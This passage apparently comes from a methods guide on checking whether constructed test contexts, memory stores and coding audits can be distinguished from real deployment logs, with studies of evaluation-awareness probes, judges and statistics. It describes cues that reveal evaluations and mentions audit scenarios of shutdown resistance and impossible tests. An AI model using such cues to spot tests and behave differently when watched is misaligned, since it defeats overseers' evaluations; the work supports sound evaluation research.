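In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how the model that writes a transcript affects judges' scores. Six models each produced transcripts from real coding conversations, and each then judged every transcript on whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most deployment-like. Which model had written the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although all the transcripts came from deployment.

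The researchers then had each judging model rewrite up to the last nine messages of the conversations. The original writer still accounted for 8.4–11.3% of the variation. Having the target model write the last few replies of a long constructed history is therefore unlikely to remove the traces of another model from the earlier ones.

Traces of another model's style in the assistant's replies are a flaw if real users' histories would contain only the target model's replies, because they help the classifier identify the constructed contexts. However, a long real history may also mix the styles of several models. Testers can run the classifier once on the users' messages alone and once on both sides of the conversation to measure how much the assistant's side contributes.

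Embeddings have a fixed length however long the text is, which makes long contexts easier to handle. Devanathan and colleagues avoided using them for whole conversations because embeddings can obscure details of structure and behaviour. For instance, two histories that differ only in one contradiction may have almost the same embedding. Embeddings capture subject matter well, so a classifier that uses them may separate the samples mostly by topic unless testers match or weight the tasks.

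### What truncation removes

Many classifiers and embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, called a window, and software often cuts off the excess without warning. Conversations in *REALTALK* average about 17,100 tokens (word fragments), so a window of 8,000 tokens holds less than half of an average conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used an embedding model with roughly this limit and truncated up to 14% of its samples, keeping the most recent text.

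Truncation removes any pattern that connects the part inside the window to the part outside it. Suppose users mention their diet in the first session and again in the last. In both the real and constructed samples, half the users say they are vegetarian in the first session and half in the last. But 30% of constructed users contradict their earlier statement, compared with 10% of real users, because the generator wrote each session separately.

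A classifier that receives only the last session cannot exceed 50% accuracy using this feature. One that receives both sessions can label a context "constructed" whenever their statements conflict. This rule correctly labels 90% of the real contexts and 30% of the constructed ones, for an average accuracy of 60%. A target model that receives the full history could use the same contradictions to tell the two kinds of context apart.

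Short windows also obscure gradual changes. Lee and colleagues found that people became more intimate over the 21 days, while generated dialogues often began at a high level of intimacy. A window containing only the final week would hide much of that difference.

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) found a similar problem in emotional support conversations. About 95% of the real conversations began with negative feelings and 67% ended with positive ones, but the mood often reversed along the way. In two of the synthetic datasets, 57% and 44% of conversations kept the same sentiment throughout, while others seemed to improve on a schedule. A classifier given only the closing turns could compare the endings, but not the number of reversals or when the recovery began.

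Testers can split a long history into pieces, score each one and average the scores. This uses all the text but still misses contradictions between pieces. Summarising the history to fit the window can also lose connections between its parts. When Lee and colleagues replaced full conversations with human-written lists of key events, two models' scores on questions that combined several sessions fell by 41–46%. The summaries had left out many of the details that linked one session to another.

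A better option is to calculate a few features from the whole history before truncating it. Testers might count the contradictions between sessions, how often the user returns to an old topic, and how much message length changes from the first session to the last. Even a very small classifier can use these numbers. Testers should also check where the memory store sits in the input. If the store comes first and the software keeps only the most recent text, the classifier may never receive it.

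### Features of a memory store

A memory store is usually short enough to fit inside the window, but a classifier that treats it as ordinary text may overlook how the entries relate to each other and to the history. Testers can measure those relations directly:

- **Number of entries**, in total and per session of history.
- **Age**, such as the median and maximum number of days since the system saved an entry.
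- **Duplicates**, the share of entries that repeat another entry in the same or similar words.
- **Stale facts**, the share of entries that were once true but that a later message shows to be out of date.
- **Contradictions**, the number of pairs of entries that cannot both be true.
- **Agreement with the history**, the share of entries that the conversations support, and the share of important facts in the conversations that reached the store.

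Two studies of donated ChatGPT records provide real values for comparison. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 65 of the 80 users had memory entries, with an average of about 32 each. The entries came from 1,058 conversations, in which about one user message in eleven led to an update. Users explicitly requested only 4% of the entries.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory records from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Again, over 95% were created automatically. Users averaged nine records each, with entries from the same conversation grouped into one record. By the same count, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* has about 16 per user, and it recruited only people with at least 100 conversations. The right number of entries for a constructed store therefore depends on how heavily its supposed owner uses the product.

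Real memory stores have flaws that a generator may not reproduce. Zaman and Hoque describe passing symptoms recorded as lasting traits, such as a user's persistent cough. Such an entry will often be out of date within weeks. They also found health information in 41% of memory records but only 21% of conversations, so a store is not a random sample of what the user said.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* measured in several ways how well entries agreed with the user's history. In one, a language model rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased in the history, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana." Some real entries only looked unsupported because they came from uploaded files that were missing from the records. If every entry in a constructed store follows exactly from the conversations,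 a classifier may use that accuracy to identify the store as constructed.

Word overlap is an easier way to measure agreement, but it depends on how much text the analyst includes. On average, 47% of an entry's words appeared in the message that triggered it, 63% in the conversation up to that point and 84% once the researchers added the user's earlier memories. A longer text will match more of an entry's words by chance, so testers should calculate overlap using histories of similar length in both samples.

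Both studies are limited as guides to current stores. They recovered entries from a log of memory updates, not a snapshot of the store, so the log can include entries that ChatGPT later changed or deleted. They also describe an older design. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, and OpenAI has since announced a system it calls "dreaming", in which a background process builds the memory from many conversations. This process may well merge duplicates and remove stale facts, so testers should measure stores from the version they want to imitate.

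### The target model's internal activations

Testers with access to the target model's weights can train a classifier on its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a context. One advantage is that these activations come from exactly the input the target would receive in the test. The classifier can still miss a lot, because analysts often take activations from only one layer at the last token, and a linear probe can use only information that is available there in a simple form.

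A probe can also detect something other than realism, such as format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) investigated probes that researchers had used as evidence of evaluation awareness. Such probes typically learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. The two groups differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates such as multiple choice.

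Devbunova used four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The first set contained benchmark questions from three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The second contained ordinary requests, which were first messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the third, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions, which gave real requests in a test format. The fourth used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset, to stand in for test prompts in a conversational format.

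The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova selected messages to match their lengths, which left 1,076 prompts on each side. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The paired probe learned from all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, they labelled the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

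| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had been trained into responding to the format of the prompt. It labelled 94.5% of real requests as evaluation when they were formatted like benchmark questions, and it missed every conversational test prompt. The results were almost identical at the other layers Devbunova reports.

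Two further checks support this explanation. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in an academic tone without changing their structure, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language was not the cause. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, which shows that the answers had been hiding part of the effect.

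The paired probe's 7.2% is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sets it was trained on, so it could have learned the quirks of each set, such as DeepSeek's phrasing in the rewrites. An opening line from MuTual also might contain no sign of a test. The experiment is strong evidence that the standard probe relied on format, at least in this one fairly small model, but weaker evidence that the paired probe detected evaluation itself.

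Testers can use the same design on constructed contexts. Suppose every constructed session opens with a greeting and ends with thanks, while real sessions rarely do either. The testers could have a language model add greetings and thanks to some real sessions and remove them from some constructed ones, then train the classifier on all four groups. If accuracy stays high on held-out contexts, the classifier must be using something other than the greetings and thanks. Some of the held-out rewrites should come from a different language model, so the classifier cannot rely on the rewriter's style.

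To test whether the target acts on what a probe detects, researchers can change the target's activations. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing activation patterns linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Such interventions provide better evidence that the target uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone.

### Adding features one group at a time

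A single accuracy from a classifier with every feature gives testers little idea of what to repair. They can learn more by adding the features in groups:

1. List the feature groups and fix their order before running any tests. Start with simple features such as length, and leave out metadata that the target model never receives.
2. Train the classifier on the first group and record its accuracy on the held-out contexts.
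3. Add the next group, retrain with the same split and settings, and record the new accuracy. Repeat until every group is in.
4. Run each group on its own as well, because groups that overlap share their information and the earlier one gets the credit.
5. Run the real-versus-real control at every step for comparison.
6. When accuracy jumps, find the features responsible. If they are artefacts of processing, remove them and repeat the steps from that point.

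The testers in the invented example might get these results:

| Group added | All groups so far | This group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions, turns and words | 51% | 51% |
| Punctuation, formatting and typing errors | 53% | 53% |
| Word counts | 57% | 56% |
| Links between sessions | 60% | 57% |
| Memory-store features | 68% | 66% |

Word counts alone give the 56% reported earlier. The largest increase comes from the memory store, whose features reach 66% by themselves. The testers find that 12% of the entries in real stores are out of date, compared with 1% in constructed ones, which gives them a specific difference to fix. The smaller increases might be due to chance.

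Accuracy sometimes falls when testers add a group of features. A perfect classifier could ignore the new features, so the best possible accuracy cannot fall, but a trained classifier may fit accidental patterns in them. The new features may therefore contain tells even when accuracy falls.

This procedure does not work directly for a classifier that reads full text, because it receives all the text's features at once. Testers can remove features instead. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with classifiers that identify which of several chat models wrote a response. Accuracy was 95.1% after the researchers removed punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% after they also shuffled the words. It dropped sharply only when they shuffled the letters. A simple linear classifier reached 85.5%, so most of the information was in the choice of words.

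*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses a longer sequence of edits for a similar task. It trims up to 15 words from each end of a response, strips the formatting, and then removes capitalization and punctuation. In separate versions, a language model paraphrases about a third of the sentences or the whole response. Trimming is particularly useful for constructed histories because stock greetings and offers of further help tend to appear at the start or end of replies.

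Testers should retrain the classifier after each removal. Otherwise its accuracy may fall only because the altered text is unlike its training data. If testers paraphrase the text, they should paraphrase both samples with the same model, which makes their styles more similar. If the classifier can still separate the samples, they are more likely to differ in what the users and the assistant talk about.

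## Choosing and training the classifier

The testers in the invented example now try a more powerful classifier on the same contexts, split in the same way. Their first classifier, a linear model that received only word counts, labelled 56% of the held-out contexts correctly. The new one, a small language model that they fine-tune (train further) on the full text of the training contexts, labels 71% correctly, or 852 out of 1,200. The linear model must therefore have missed much of the difference between the samples.

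A score well above 50% from any classifier is evidence of a difference, but testers can conclude little from a score near 50% until they know what their classifier can detect.

### Linear models, fine-tuned models and judges

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the context "constructed" if the total passes a cut-off. Logistic regression is the usual choice. It finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. It trains in seconds, can be trained on a few hundred contexts if there are not too many features, and works on histories of any length. Testers can also read the weights to see which features matter.

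Counts can be enough for a classifier when the constructed contexts have obvious flaws. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on its 19 features of user behaviour. In airline tasks with one of its simulators, all reported scores were between 0.975 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Features such as the share of very short messages accounted for much of this performance.

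Logistic regression does not learn interactions between features by itself. In the earlier example about diet, only the contradictions between sessions separated the samples. If the two statements are separate features, each has the same average in both samples, so the model gives them no weight and scores 50%. If the testers add a feature that counts contradictions, it can reach 60%.

A fine-tuned text model can learn such combinations on its own, given enough examples. Gul and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, using 3,200 real conversations and simulated ones on the same tasks. They trained for five passes through the data and kept the version that did best on separate validation conversations. They also found that a classifier trained on one simulator was generally stricter than one trained on many, so testers should train on contexts from their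 own generator.

The main drawback of BERT-style encoders for long histories is their short context window. The original BERT accepts 512 tokens and ModernBERT accepts 8,192, and even the longer window may cover only the last few sessions.

A judge needs no training examples and can accept much longer contexts, but testers pay for every comparison. If each context in the invented example had 20,000 tokens, 600 pairs would take 24 million input tokens, or 48 million if the judge received each pair in both orders. A judge also relies on general ideas about what real use looks like, while a trained classifier learns from the deployment logs. Gul and colleagues chose a trained classifier partly because many of the qualities that make a user's messages natural are hard to list in a prompt.

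| | Linear model on counts | Fine-tuned text model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training contexts | Hundreds | Preferably thousands | None |
| Cost | Seconds on a laptop | Minutes or hours on a graphics processor | A charge for every comparison |
| Context window | No limit | Often 512 to 8,192 tokens | Often hundreds of thousands of tokens, shared between the two contexts in a pair |
| Good at detecting | Different averages in the features supplied | Wording, style and order | Implausible events and contradictions |
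| Likely to miss | Combinations of features | Rare patterns and anything outside the window | Quirks of this particular deployment |

### What a score near 50% can hide

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran many classifiers on the same 557 pairs of dialogues. The dialogues came from an experiment in which a person questioned a human and an AI system and tried to identify the human. Each classifier had to pick the dialogue with the human in each pair.

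A model based on word frequencies was right 47% of the time, while a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, was right 78% of the time. Among the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45–47% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 78%. An analyst using only the word-frequency model or only Haiku would have found no sign of a difference. The two trained models are not quite comparable, because the word-frequency model received only the answers, while DistilBERT also received the questions.

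A judge can also score about 50% by giving nearly every example the same label. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) asked two language models whether 20-row samples from census tables were real or synthetic. On one dataset, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered "real" 98.3% of the time and was right 51.9% of the time. On another, it called every table synthetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labeled all 50 tables it was given from the first dataset.

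Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for real and constructed contexts. Showing the judge a real and a constructed context together prevents it from giving both the same label, but it may then favour whichever comes first, so testers should show it each pair in both orders.

Slokom and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the first dataset. It scored only 53.8% against one of the generators that Gemini always detected. Gemini's main clue was a mismatch between a person's education level and its numeric code, which a linear model cannot easily use when it receives the two columns separately. But Gemini also had many more chances to find a mistake, because it received 20 rows at a time while the logistic regression classified single rows. Most of the planned requests to the models also failed, leaving 12 or fewer Gemini tables for each combination of generator and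 prompt.

### Limited capacity and limited variety

A classifier's capacity is the range of patterns it can represent and learn from its training data. A classifier with limited capacity can miss that the constructed contexts are all variations on a few originals.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a version of this result. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce examples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The discriminator has the same job as the classifier in a two-sample test. Let D(x) be its output for an example x, between 0 and 1. The distance that discriminators with p parameters can detect between two distributions is

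d(P, Q) = the largest possible value of |average of D under P − average of D under Q|.

Now let Q consist of just m examples drawn at random from P. Arora and colleagues show that, leaving out constants, if m is at least

(p / ε²) × log(p / ε),

then d(P, Q) is very likely to be ε or less. A discriminator that guesses "real" with probability D(x) would then have an accuracy of at most (1 + ε)/2.

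As in an opinion poll, any one discriminator's average output over m random examples is probably close to its average over all of P, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially as m grows. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. Once m is large enough, the averages are probably close for all of them at once, so none can separate P from Q.

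Q still contains only m different contexts, while P may contain an endless variety. The probability that a context is one of these m is 1 under Q and almost 0 under P, so the total variation distance is close to 1. More training data does not solve the problem, because the number of parameters sets the limit.

This means that a score near 50% does not show that histories built from templates are varied. A small set of templates may still fail, though. With ε = 0.1, which caps accuracy at 55%, the formula requires at least 100 examples per parameter, so even a model with 20 weights would need more than 2,000. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from the real distribution, whereas testers invent their templates.

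Splitting the data by template makes repetition harder to detect. In the invented example, the held-out contexts come from 30 templates that were not in the training set, and the classifier scores one context at a time. Even a very powerful classifier therefore could not learn which held-out users keep reappearing. The testers still need this split to prevent memorisation, so they should check variety separately.

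Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many distinct examples a generator can produce, based on the birthday paradox. If a generator can produce N equally likely examples, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. They drew batches of generated faces, used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye. For two of the generators, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. In another experiment, variety grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory would predict.

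Testers can use embeddings to find the most similar constructed histories and then read them. If the constructed histories come from 60 templates, ten drawn at random have a slightly better than even chance of including two from the same template. Ten real contexts from different users should rarely contain such a close match.

Repetition limits the behavioural test's results to 60 kinds of user, however many contexts the testers generate. It probably won't alert a target model that receives one context at a time.

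### Too little training data

A flexible classifier can fail in the opposite way, by overfitting. The 600 constructed training contexts in the invented example come from only 30 templates, so a large network can learn to recognise those templates by their names and topics. It may label every training context correctly and still score near 50% on the held-out ones. The testers could mistake that score for evidence that the constructed contexts are realistic.

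A learning curve can help testers detect the problem, which training accuracy cannot reveal. To make one, they train the classifier on increasing amounts of the data and record the held-out accuracy each time.

In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to tell real photographs from the output of three image generators, a four-way choice in which guessing would score 25%. Doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 images per source raised the networks' accuracy from 88.3% to 93.5%, from 76.3% to 83.5% and from 80.5% to 85.1%. Nobody is likely to have 10,000 long histories to train on, so a fine-tuned model will often have less data than it could use.

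In the invented example, the testers set aside 30 of the 150 training users and 6 of the 30 training templates for validation. They use the contexts from these to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. The model scores 57% on the held-out set when trained on 120 contexts of each kind, 65% with 240, and 71% with all 480 that remain. The score is still rising, so a larger sample would probably raise it further. A score that stayed at 50% would be harder to interpret, since the classifier might need far more data before it learned anything.

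If data are scarce, testers can keep a pretrained model fixed and train only a linear classifier on its embeddings. This leaves fewer weights to learn but can lose information. On one pair of image collections, You et al. scored 74% and 82% with this method and 86% to 99.7% with networks they trained fully.

### How much the choice of classifier matters

Those fully trained networks separated photographs from the output of EDM2-XXL, a large image generator. ResNet-50 scored 99.7%, ViT-S 95.2% and ConvNeXt-T 86.4%. The ranking changed on much smaller images from another generator, where ConvNeXt-T did best with 98.4%.

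The choice of network mattered more when the difference was subtle. You et al. also compared the output of EDM2-XXL with that of EDM2-XS, the smallest model in the same family. ResNet-50 told them apart with 74.9% accuracy, against 59.6% for ViT-S and 57.4% for ConvNeXt-T. Depending on the network, an analyst could have concluded that the two collections were clearly different or fairly similar. When both samples came from the same generator, all three networks scored between 50.1% and 50.8%, so the higher scores reflect real differences between the collections.

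One classifier may detect generated text that another misses. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight language models write replies to social media posts in the style of particular users. A fine-tuned BERT classifier classified at least 85% of replies correctly when the models received only a description of the user. Giving the models examples of the user's writing and related earlier posts lowered the classifier's accuracy.

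The researchers then had each model write 20 versions of every reply, and a random forest trained on simple counts picked the version most likely to pass as human. BERT's accuracy typically fell by another 5–10 percentage points but stayed above 50%, because selecting replies this way removed only some of the differences that BERT could use. Low BERT accuracy also did not guarantee a close match to real users. Two of the models that were harder for BERT to detect were among the furthest from real users in topics and emotions.

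It is sensible to use at least two types of classifier, and to decide before scoring the held-out contexts which one will provide the main result. Testers who try ten classifiers on the held-out set and report the highest accuracy will probably overstate the difference between constructed and real contexts.

### Pairwise judging of coding audits

Most published tests for long agent transcripts use a judge. Kissane and colleagues describe in detail how much such a test depends on the judge and the comparison set. They used real deployment materials to raise the average realism win rate of their coding audits from 4.6% to 32.8%.

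Each audit gave the target model a codebase with a real bug and a test that no honest fix could pass, along with an instruction not to change the tests. The researchers ran ten audits for each of five versions of this scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor, which staged the scenario, and the target. The judge was Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. It received an audit and a real Claude Code transcript, was told that one was synthetic, and ranked them by realism. It compared each audit with 25 real transcripts from the first author's own work.

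Some of the real codebases available to the auditor closely matched the scenarios, but using less relevant ones lowered the win rate only slightly. Real materials also helped in audits of routine programming tasks, but giving the auditor examples of real user messages made little difference in a test of sycophancy.

The judge's written reasoning suggested what had improved, as it less often described the audit as too clean, the user's behavior as unrealistic or the pressure on the target as artificial. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, perhaps because a more complicated codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

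In one experiment, two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, differed dramatically in how well they detected the same audits, while changing the target model had little effect on the scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same prompt but had each target model judge its own audits. Win rates for standard audits ranged from 1% with GPT-5.5 to 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A win rate of 32.8% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge might therefore be much lower with a stronger judge.

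Judges also mistake real sessions for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly an evaluation) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes gave real Claude Code sessions very low scores. Williams and colleagues found that a GPT-5.2 judge labelled 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations. Many of these came from users testing the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

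Pairing the transcripts does not remove this bias. Kissane and colleagues also assembled a mixed set of 30 real transcripts, with 10 from Claude Code, 10 harmful WildChat requests and 10 WildChat conversations with users in vulnerable or unusual situations. When both transcripts in a pair came from this set, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful request as the evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

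Such a judge may detect a high-stakes audit however realistic the surrounding material is. In a scenario where the target could resist being shut down, audits with real materials won almost none of their comparisons with the mixed set. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. A trained classifier has no such prior bias toward treating harmful requests as signs of an audit, because it learns from the logs how common they are.

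The researchers also tried asking the judge to find one audit among many real transcripts. The long transcripts filled the context window and used up the researchers' request limits. The judge could also pick the odd one out for irrelevant reasons, such as length. Comparing transcripts in pairs reduces this problem, but the 25 transcripts came from a single programmer, so an audit could still lose a comparison partly because it did not resemble that person's work.

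### OpenAI's test of simulated tools

Williams and colleagues report a result much closer to parity. They wanted to predict how a new model would behave in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, without letting it act on live systems. They took about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.4 simulate the results of the new model's tool calls.

This tool simulator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the codebase from that time, search a database of past tool calls and results, and make read-only requests to network services.

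A GPT-5.4 judge tested realism by trying to pick the real final turn of a session. It saw the start of the real session and two versions of the final turn in random order, one real and one from the new model working with simulated tools. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately revised the simulator's prompt to make the simulation more convincing and the judge's prompt to make the judge more discerning. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it. Each kind of help tested also appeared to raise this rate by itself.

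Strengthening the judge along with the simulator is a good precaution. When Gul and colleagues trained a simulator against a fixed classifier, it learned to fool the classifier within 75 training steps, mostly by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Testers who copy OpenAI's method should end with a round that improves the judge, then measure the win rate on sessions that weren't used to tune either prompt.

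The 49.5% figure may still overstate the realism of the simulation. GPT-5.4 wrote the real final turns, and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. Trained classifiers are good at identifying which language model wrote a text, so one might have separated the two versions by style alone, although the judge evidently could not.

A more important limitation for constructed contexts is that both versions followed the same real history, so the judge was comparing only one simulated turn with one real turn. The result is good evidence that a language model with enough help can imitate tool results inside a real session, but no evidence that it can invent the weeks of conversation and saved notes that come before.

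Testers could adapt the design to cover more of the history. They might keep a user's real sessions up to some date, construct the next one, and have a judge or trained classifier compare it with the user's real next session. Repeating this with two, five and ten constructed sessions would show how quickly the imitation becomes detectable.

### Planting a known tell

A classifier with a high overall score can still do badly on some kinds of text. In Hager and colleagues' *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, had the best overall accuracy, at 89%. But it was right only 59% of the time on pairs where the AI participant was Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Opus 4.6 detected Eliza every time, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% on modern chatbots instructed to act like a shy, nerdy student.

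Testers can look for blind spots with a positive control, in which they plant a known tell at a known rate and check whether the classifier finds it. If the tell is a contradiction between sessions, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Randomly divide the real users into groups A and B, as in the real-versus-real control.
2. Add a sentence about the user's diet to the first session of every context and another to the last. In each position, half the sentences in each group should say that the user is vegetarian and half that they eat meat.
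3. In group A, make the two sentences agree in every context. In group B, make them disagree in a chosen share of contexts, q.
4. Train the classifier to tell A from B, with the same settings as in the main test, and score it on users it has not seen.

Both groups receive the same kinds of added sentence, so the classifier cannot succeed just by detecting edits. The groups differ only in how often the sentences disagree, so the total variation distance between the groups is q and the best possible accuracy is (1 + q)/2.

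The testers in the invented example might get these results:

| Contexts in group B with a contradiction | Best possible accuracy | Linear model on word counts | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 60% | 49% | 54% |
| 40% | 70% | 50% | 65% |

The linear model fails at every contradiction rate, so its 56% in the main test can't show whether the constructed histories contain contradictions. The fine-tuned model finds most of the difference when 40% of contexts contain a contradiction, but much less at 20%. If only a tenth of the constructed histories contradicted themselves, it would probably miss the contradictions. Its training set is smaller than in the main test, as in the real-versus-real control, so these results may slightly understate its ability.

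One planted tell covers only one kind of flaw. The testers should also plant something simpler, such as a stock phrase, and something in the memory store, such as duplicate entries. If the classifier finds the stock phrase but misses the planted contradiction, its context window may be cutting off the first session.

A failed control is harder to interpret with a judge. The judge may detect the contradiction and still label the context real, because real people contradict themselves too. Testers can check this by asking it separately whether the user's statements conflict. If it finds the conflicts but does not treat them as a sign of construction, it is better to have the judge count contradictions in both samples and give those counts to a trained classifier.

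## Sample size, repeated users and statistical significance

In the invented example, the linear model correctly labelled 672 of the 1,200 held-out contexts (56%). The chance that random guessing would do as well depends on the number of held-out contexts and on how many different users and templates they came from.

### The null distribution

If constructed contexts and deployment logs have the same distribution, each guess about a held-out context is like a coin toss. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use this fact to calculate how far accuracy would stray from 50% by chance. The number of correct guesses out of n held-out contexts follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of ½. When n is large, the accuracy is approximately normal, with a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

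For 1,200 contexts, the standard deviation of accuracy under random guessing is 1.44 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is 6 points above chance, which gives a z-score (the distance from the expected value in standard deviations) of about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a z-score that high about once in 60,000 tests.

A one-sided test at the 5% level counts only high accuracy as evidence. Its cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, which is 52.4% for 1,200 held-out contexts and 58.2% for 100. A two-sided test also counts accuracy far below 50%, which doubles the p-value. It suits a judge, who can be consistently wrong, whereas a trained classifier has learned from the labels which contexts are constructed and which are real.

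### How many contexts to hold out

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give this approximation:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds ½, and α is the false alarm rate that the testers accept. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The term ε√n measures the signal, the term after it comes from the cut-off, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single guess, which is either right or wrong.

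For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, solving for n gives

n = [ (0.822 + 0.842 × √(¼ − ε²)) / ε ]²

| True accuracy of the classifier | Held-out contexts needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 51% | 15,455 |

Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of contexts needed. A team could probably find 153 long histories from different users, but very few teams could find 7,700 real ones and construct the same number.

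The accuracy in the table is that of the classifier the testers train, which may be much less accurate than the best possible one. When the samples differ in obvious ways, small test sets are enough. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from different subject areas of a machine-learning conference, using between 138 and 394 held-out papers, and their neural-network test detected the difference in every trial.

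### Dividing the data between training and testing

A context used for training can't also be in the held-out set. More training data raises ε and more held-out data raises √n, so the testers want the split that makes ε√n largest.

The fine-tuned model's learning curve from the invented example shows the trade. Suppose the testers had only 600 contexts of each kind in total, set none aside for validation, and could treat them all as independent:

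| Training contexts of each kind | Held-out contexts in total | Accuracy | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 960 | 57% | 4.3 |
| 240 | 720 | 65% | 8.0 |
| 480 | 240 | 71% | 6.5 |

The middle split gives the strongest evidence of a difference, although the last one produces the better classifier.

Theory gives some guidance on how to split the data between training and testing. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, studied linear classifiers on two normal distributions with different means and found that power was highest with half the data in each set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a related test that learns a measure of similarity between examples. In their analysis, the best training set size grows roughly as the total sample size to the power ¾, so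 with 16 times as much data, the training set should be only about 8 times as large. The results differ partly because Kim and colleagues let the number of features grow with the sample size, so the classifier always has more to learn. Neither result covers a fine-tuned text model, so testers would do better to choose the split using a learning curve from a small pilot.

Random forests don't need a separate test set. Each tree in a forest trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves out about a third of the examples. In *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) classify each example using only the trees that never trained on it, so every example serves for both training and testing. In their simulations this raised power substantially. But the guesses are no longer independent, so the binomial distribution does not apply. Hediger and colleagues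 instead shuffle the labels many times, retrain the forest each time, and count how often the shuffled labels give an error as low as the real labels do.

### Why repeated users weaken the evidence

The binomial calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, but in the invented example each held-out user supplies four contexts and each held-out template supplies 20. If a user writes long, polished messages, the classifier may mistake all four of their contexts for constructed ones, and those four errors provide little more evidence than one would.

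Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. For groups of m contexts,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The within-group correlation ρ is 0 if success on one context in a group doesn't help predict success on the others, and 1 if the classifier gets either all the contexts in a group right or all of them wrong.

Suppose ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 for the real contexts and 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 for the constructed ones. The two samples are equal in size, so the variance of the overall accuracy is multiplied by their average, 3.2. The 1,200 held-out contexts are equivalent to 1,200/3.2 = 375 independent ones. The standard deviation rises from 1.44 to 2.58 percentage points, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.3.

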